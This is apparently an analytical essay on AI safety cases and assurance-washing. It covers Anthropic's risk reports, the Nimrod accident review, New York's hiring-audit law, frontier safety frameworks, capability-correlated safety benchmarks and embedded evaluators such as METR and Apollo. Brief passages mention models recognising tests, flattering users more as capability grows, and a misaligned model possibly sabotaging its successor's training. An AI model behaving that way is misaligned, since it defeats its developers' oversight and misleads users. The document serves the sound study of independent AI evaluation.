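In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again called the risk very low but not negligible. The outside evaluator METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found several of the sub-claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are evidence against frequent problems, but much weaker evidence against rare ones or against a model that behaves badly only when the stakes are unusually high.

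By August the argument was more elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims about misalignment, some with several sub-claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities, which is narrower than the earlier claim that the model was unreliable at complex work. Another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats, an assumption that many safety cases leave unstated. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

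Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also changes the conclusion, rating the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A developer that lowers its published confidence when the evidence worsens is using a safety case properly. But neither rating has a number attached, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

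### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. Since modifications that began in the 1960s, the design had allowed fuel to reach pipes at 400 degrees.

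A safety case completed the year before the aircraft was lost described the Nimrod as safe. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the case and left 40 percent of the risks without a proper resolution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The people responsible signed it off during a slide presentation. According to a later speech by Haddon-Cave, the engineers and crews at the Nimrods' home base had no part in the case, and very few of them knew it existed.

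In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the Haddon-Cave review says the safety work on the Nimrod became a box-ticking exercise because people generally assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Those 30 years were some evidence of safety. But the aircraft were ageing, the air force was using them harder than before, and people had grown used to the fuel leaks that occurred in the 1970s and 1980s. A good test record loses its value when the conditions it describes no longer hold, as happened here.

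Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Many were long and obscure, gave as much space to trivial hazards as to deadly ones, and went unused once they were finished. Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure and seldom asked whether the argument was sound. He had also seen diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warned that such complexity gives false comfort. The result was "paper safety", which made people less careful because they believed somebody else had dealt with the danger.

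### Looking for reasons why a system is unsafe

Leveson, who argues that safety belongs to whole systems, thinks the safety case method itself is partly to blame for the flaws in the Nimrod safety case. In a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will find reasons why it is. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, because people who look for hazards are more likely to find them.

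Barrett and colleagues consider the same problem for AI. A developer who wants to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks may, without being dishonest, choose an unusually hard test and use the model's failure as evidence. In most of engineering, a harder test gives stronger evidence of safety, but here it gives weaker evidence, so a developer who takes pride in tough testing can be misled.

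Haddon-Cave responded to such criticism by proposing to keep safety cases but reform them. The speech calls them "invaluable" when used properly. The review recommended renaming them "risk cases" and having the armed forces write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. It said the cases should be short and easy to understand, and should argue that the risks are under control, and identify where they aren't, instead of arguing that the system is safe. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

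A new name alone does little to counter the bias. Anthropic calls its 2025 document a risk report, but still begins the introduction by saying it will argue that its models pose no significant risk. The repeated questions about deception do more, because each one makes the authors look for a way they could be wrong.

Assurance 2.0 requires that search. Once someone raises a defeater, the claim it casts doubt on counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, until the team making the case refutes the defeater, changes the system or the argument, or explicitly accepts the remaining doubt as minor. The Nimrod team could not have signed off its safety case with 40 percent of the risks unresolved without openly breaking this rule.

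Barrett and colleagues recommend searching for flaws in a safety case in several rounds. The people who wrote the case first attack it themselves, for example by imagining that it has already failed and asking why. Then colleagues who did not work on it attack it, followed by outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite an example in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch by accident. One of the people involved attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers had not set out to confirm that the system was safe.

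They compare the arrangement to a trial, where a biased defence and a biased prosecution together help the court reach a fair verdict. The comparison works only if the prosecution is about as strong as the defence. A developer may have fifty people building the system and its safety case and two people looking for flaws, all working for an executive who has announced a release date. This is one reason to involve outside reviewers.

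The search also has no natural end, since failing to find another defeater doesn't mean none exists. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the defeaters that are most likely to be true and easiest to investigate. The hospital would probably first email the vendor to ask whether the version number changes whenever the model does. It might then ask the night-shift nurses, who are the most likely to have seen a patient with a reading of 92 collapse in the waiting room.

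## Assurance-washing and independent assessment

A hospital can rarely examine a vendor's safety evidence itself, so it may rely on a benchmark score, an audit report or a certificate. These help only if an unsafe product would have done worse in the same assessment. Critics accuse companies and governments of assurance-washing, which means using the appearance of testing, audit or certification to win confidence that the evidence does not support.

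### From ethics-washing to assurance-washing

The term "assurance-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which environmentalists have used since the 1980s for companies that advertise themselves as greener than they are. Critics of AI first applied the idea to ethics. In a 2019 op-ed against the European guidelines, Metzinger dismissed the idea of a trustworthy machine and accused the guidelines' supporters of using ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy" (quoted from the excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

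As companies moved from publishing principles to commissioning inspections, critics extended the charge of ethics-washing to the inspections. In 2022 Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, writing for the German Marshall Fund, warned of "audit-washing", in which a superficial audit makes a harmful system look respectable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies its title to presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety. Both practices are forms of assurance-washing because they rely on evidence that is weaker than it looks, whereas ethics-washing can rely on a company's stated values alone.

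"AI washing" means overstating how much AI a product uses, as when a vendor sells a fixed questionnaire as an AI triage assistant. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 over claims about their use of AI. A vendor is instead assurance-washing if it sells a hospital a real language model with a certificate for its data storage and lets the hospital believe somebody tested the model's medical judgement.

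Assurance-washing doesn't require anyone to lie. An assessment can mislead because it covers too little, it checks procedures instead of results, the assessor depends on the company for income, or the score goes up whenever a model becomes more capable, whether or not it becomes safer.

### What New York's hiring audits leave out

New York City has run the best-documented experiment with compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, to post the report online, and to tell applicants about the software.

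The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects and divides it by the share for the most selected group. If the software picks 50 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 42/50, or 0.84, just above the four-fifths threshold used by American employment regulators.

The audits cover only race, gender and combinations of the two. In 2023 federal regulators settled their first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that rejected all older applicants. A New York audit would not have tested for age bias. An impact ratio also does not measure how well the software chooses employees, since a program that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing the number, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

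The study *Null Compliance* (2024) describes what happened in the first months. Posing as job seekers, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. It would be easy to conclude that about 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law, but the researchers give seven reasons why an investigator might find nothing:

- the employer does not use such software;
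- it uses the software but has never heard of the law;
- it has decided that the law does not apply to its software;
- it is still looking or waiting for an auditor;
- it has had an audit and decided that publishing the result is too risky;
- it notifies applicants by email or post instead of on its website;
- it has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are violations, but an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". It arises mainly because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

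Nearly all of the published ratios were above 0.8. The software may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private because a bad ratio is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. The researchers put the maximum fine for publishing nothing at $547,500 a year, and a large discrimination case can cost much more.

Later evidence suggests that some of the silence concealed violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had identified one violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors identified 17 possible ones. Because these violations were only possible ones and the number of companies was small, the findings don't give a rate for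 the whole city.

An employer that posts nothing is not assurance-washing, because it has made no claim. The charge would fit a software vendor that advertised having "passed" a New York audit, because these audits have no pass mark. Comparing two published audits is also risky. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

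### Safety frameworks that set few limits

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall came from not adopting methods that other companies had already described.

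The frameworks mostly described procedures and seldom specified the results they had to achieve. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them, or stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" qualified many important steps, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

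The twelve companies scored especially low on what the researchers call assurance processes, meaning positive evidence that a model is safe from loss of control when security and safeguards against misuse are not enough. Scores ranged from 0 to 30 percent, with a median of 6 percent. This was the weakest area among the measures for treating risks, but the median for having an executive risk officer was even lower, at zero. All twelve companies also scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

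These grades measure what companies have promised, and a company may do more or less than its framework commits it to. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the law gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a developer that has promised only to "consider" a pause is unlikely to break that commitment.

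Some frameworks also tied their standards to those of competitors. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. This reasoning is defensible for one company, but if every company adopts it, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

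Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, made a broader charge in 2025. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. They are mainly concerned with military uses, where they think this lowers the standard a system has to meet. In nuclear power, society had accepted certain limits on risk, and engineers had to show that a plant stayed within them. They argue that AI developers have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable.

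Safety terms can lose some of their meaning when they are borrowed. In industrial control systems, for example, a "safety integrity level" is a target for the probability of dangerous failure. At the strictest level, equipment in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" specify precautions for models with particular abilities, but no failure rate. This use of "level" is fair because Anthropic based it on laboratory biosafety levels, which also prescribe precautions. The charge of assurance-washing is more convincing when a company calls a risk "acceptable" without saying how large it is or who accepted it.

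### Assessors who depend on the assessed

Under New York's law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or in the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence that auditors' independence matters comes from a study of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories traditionally hired their own environmental auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for a random selection of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. Auditors working under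 the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much payment alone contributed. The repeat measurements were probably important, and they are harder to arrange for AI. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney, but if two evaluators disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, there may be no agreed measurement to settle it.

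### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A test score can also mislead when the assessor is entirely independent. Ren and colleagues wanted to know how many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They proceeded like this:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions.
2. They combined the 12 results into one ability score per model, with weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. This single score captured about 71 percent of it.
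3. They ranked the models by ability and again by each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of about 0.82.

| Benchmark | What a good score is supposed to show | Correlation with general ability |
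|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text-based games | −0.50 |
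| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |

A developer could move up the first four rankings by training a bigger model and then announce that the model was safer. More capable models did worse on the last two rankings, flattering users more. Ren and colleagues also cite a misleading report in which Google DeepMind used one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure. The benchmark's creators had included that part to check ordinary question answering, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with model ability.

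A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. If a more capable triage model misses fewer emergencies, its patients are safer. The correlation matters when a company claims credit for safety work, or when a buyer assumes that the score covers problems that greater capability does not solve. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one.

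The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether models know how confident to be, and one had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy while the other had only 0.20. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found something similar in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines precision and the detection rate:

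F1 = 2 × precision × detection / (precision + detection)

About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" detects every unsafe record and is right 52.7 percent of the time, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 × 1 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The models' F1 scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a standard test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with those scores.

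That second figure was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested nine models, and it fell as they added more. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks also disappeared when the number of models rose from 7 to 18. Ren and colleagues tested more models, but these date from 2024 or earlier, so the values in the table may not hold for current ones. Their advice to calculate and publish the correlation for each benchmark is still useful even if the values have changed.

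Low ability can make a model look safe too. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the study, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each task it completes. The highest safety score, 0.89, went to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that recognised only 4 percent of R-Judge's safe records as safe. The score does not show whether the model refused many of the harmful tasks or was simply bad at them.

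Most benchmarks are also narrow. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test only for risks their creators defined in advance. Most use a pass rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, this gives about 1 unrefused request concerning self-harm per 100,000 queries, and about 7 concerning hate. The refusal rates alone, 98 and 95 percent, make the two risks look much more alike.

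### Proposals for third-party assurance and certification

One remedy is more assessment by outsiders. EU law lets the makers of most listed high-risk systems assess themselves, and Britain has no general law requiring an outside check, so much of the demand has to come from buyers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published in September 2025, set out the British government's plan to encourage outside assessment. It counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and estimated that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of that market. The government promised an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium that would draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession.

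A skills framework would help a hospital choose a competent assessor. But the plan treats assurance largely as an industry that will grow and lead more firms to adopt AI. Growth is a poor measure of whether assurance works, because a lenient audit adds as much to the market's value as a strict one and may well bring more repeat business. The plan also dates from Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026.

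*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes in more detail what an assessor would do. It distinguishes an audit, which usually examines a finished system's results and looks for violations, from assurance, which also examines how people built the system and helps them improve it along the way. The assessor first establishes who is responsible for what, then interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, grades each stage of the work against a list of good practices, and writes a report with recommendations.

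The researchers tried this on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each system, which is encouraging, but they were testing their own method and did not try to show that a better process leads to better results. The friendly relationship also makes the assessor less independent. An assessor who advised the hospital to raise its oxygen threshold in March is not the best person to judge in September whether the new threshold is safe. Accountants have rules against reviewing their own work for this reason.

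*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying results instead. Its argument starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose half of all triage assistants are good and worth £100,000 to a hospital, and half are poor and worth £40,000. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay about £70,000, the average value. A vendor that needs £80,000 to cover the cost of building a good one will cut corners or leave the market, and average quality falls. Voluntary disclosure does not solve the problem, because a vendor that honestly lists its product's weaknesses helps competitors and plaintiffs, which puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that disclose nothing.

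An independent certificate could break this cycle if it showed how a product performs in real use and whether it does any good. For the triage assistant, that would mean following patients for months. The vendor may have replaced the language model by then, so a certificate would need an expiry date and a rule about which changes cancel it. Companies that need certificates also usually choose and pay the certifier, so certification would have to avoid the problem in Gujarat.

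### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators of the most advanced models often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't examine by testing the model. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

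In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI announced assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

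| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, under a commitment to ongoing access | Pilots, including six people from Apollo Research for four months and a six-week project by Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Whatever the agreed scope allows, in a secure area on site |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its results and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
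| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Independence | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially | Assessors disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods |

Both arrangements go well beyond the twelve frameworks of 2025, in which no company promised to avoid interfering with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's arrangement is the more open, at least for METR; Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that access limited to an agreed scope falls short of what Altman had pledged.

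An assessment with a limited scope can still be useful if readers know its limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A good result would show that the tests are good, but not that OpenAI's models pass them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo's staff explain publicly under what conditions they worked and what they could not do. Such explanations help keep readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a broad one, and an honest developer has very little to lose by allowing them.

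Funding is the least settled part of independent evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no established system for funding it, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it would lose business if its evaluators deterred those customers. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. A levy on developers, paid into a fund that an independent body distributes, would be closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

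Gyges (2026), the plan's harshest critic, wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it granted. Gyges was writing in September, before the METR team had started. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

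The point about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank cannot remove them. METR's staff can only publish their conclusions, and Anthropic can expel them. The arrangement still has some value because expelling them after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, but this deters the company only while it cares about its reputation for safety. The social ties are also a real weakness, though hard to avoid in a field where most of the experts know each other. Access also does not guarantee a good assessment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well.

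### What a charge of washing has to show

Imperfect assurance can do some good. Burr and Leslie argue that writing an assurance case exposes gaps in the evidence and weak steps in the argument, so the team can fix them. They also want the people affected to take part, partly to answer the charge of ethics-washing. A company that only wants to look responsible would probably find such a process harder to control than a document it writes alone.

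METR's earlier work includes an example of outside review having an effect. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research, and expected the company to revise its public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists private evidence that its reviewers saw, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The arrangement was voluntary, and METR had no power to compel anything. If Anthropic made the expected changes, the review still produced a more accurate account of the risk than the company would have published alone.

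To support a charge of assurance-washing, a critic has to show what the company claimed, or knowingly let people believe, and how far the evidence falls short of it. Proof that an assessment was narrow, voluntary or paid for is not enough. Suppose a vendor states that an outside firm tested its triage assistant on 200 urgent adult patients and found no misses. The test is weak, but the claim is accurate. If the vendor's brochure turns this into "independently proven safe", the claim goes beyond the evidence, because 200 cases without a miss are far too few to prove safety. The critic does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. Ren and colleagues allow that people may exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" without meaning to.

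Careless accusations also do harm. Companies that disclose weaknesses already take a risk that silent competitors avoid. If critics treat every incomplete report as fraud, lawyers will advise companies to publish less, as they may already have done with some employers in New York.

The most basic sign a buyer can look for is whether the assessment names a version, a use and a result that would have counted as failure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases its whole approach on this, asking evaluators to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly. It warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

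For a benchmark, the buyer can ask how a trivial program would score and how closely the results follow general ability. For a redacted report, it matters whether the assessor was free to warn readers if the missing passages were important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

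How a vendor or assessor responded to a bad result is even more informative. A vendor that delayed a release, withdrew a feature or lowered its published confidence has acted on evidence against its commercial interest. So has an assessor that refused to certify a paying customer's product. Suppose a certifier has examined 200 triage products and approved every one. If its test is sound, the 3/n formula implies that no more than about 1.5 percent of such products are unsafe. That would be a remarkably low rate for such a young industry, so the test may be too lenient. Before relying on the certificate, the hospital should ask the certifier to describe a product that would fail.
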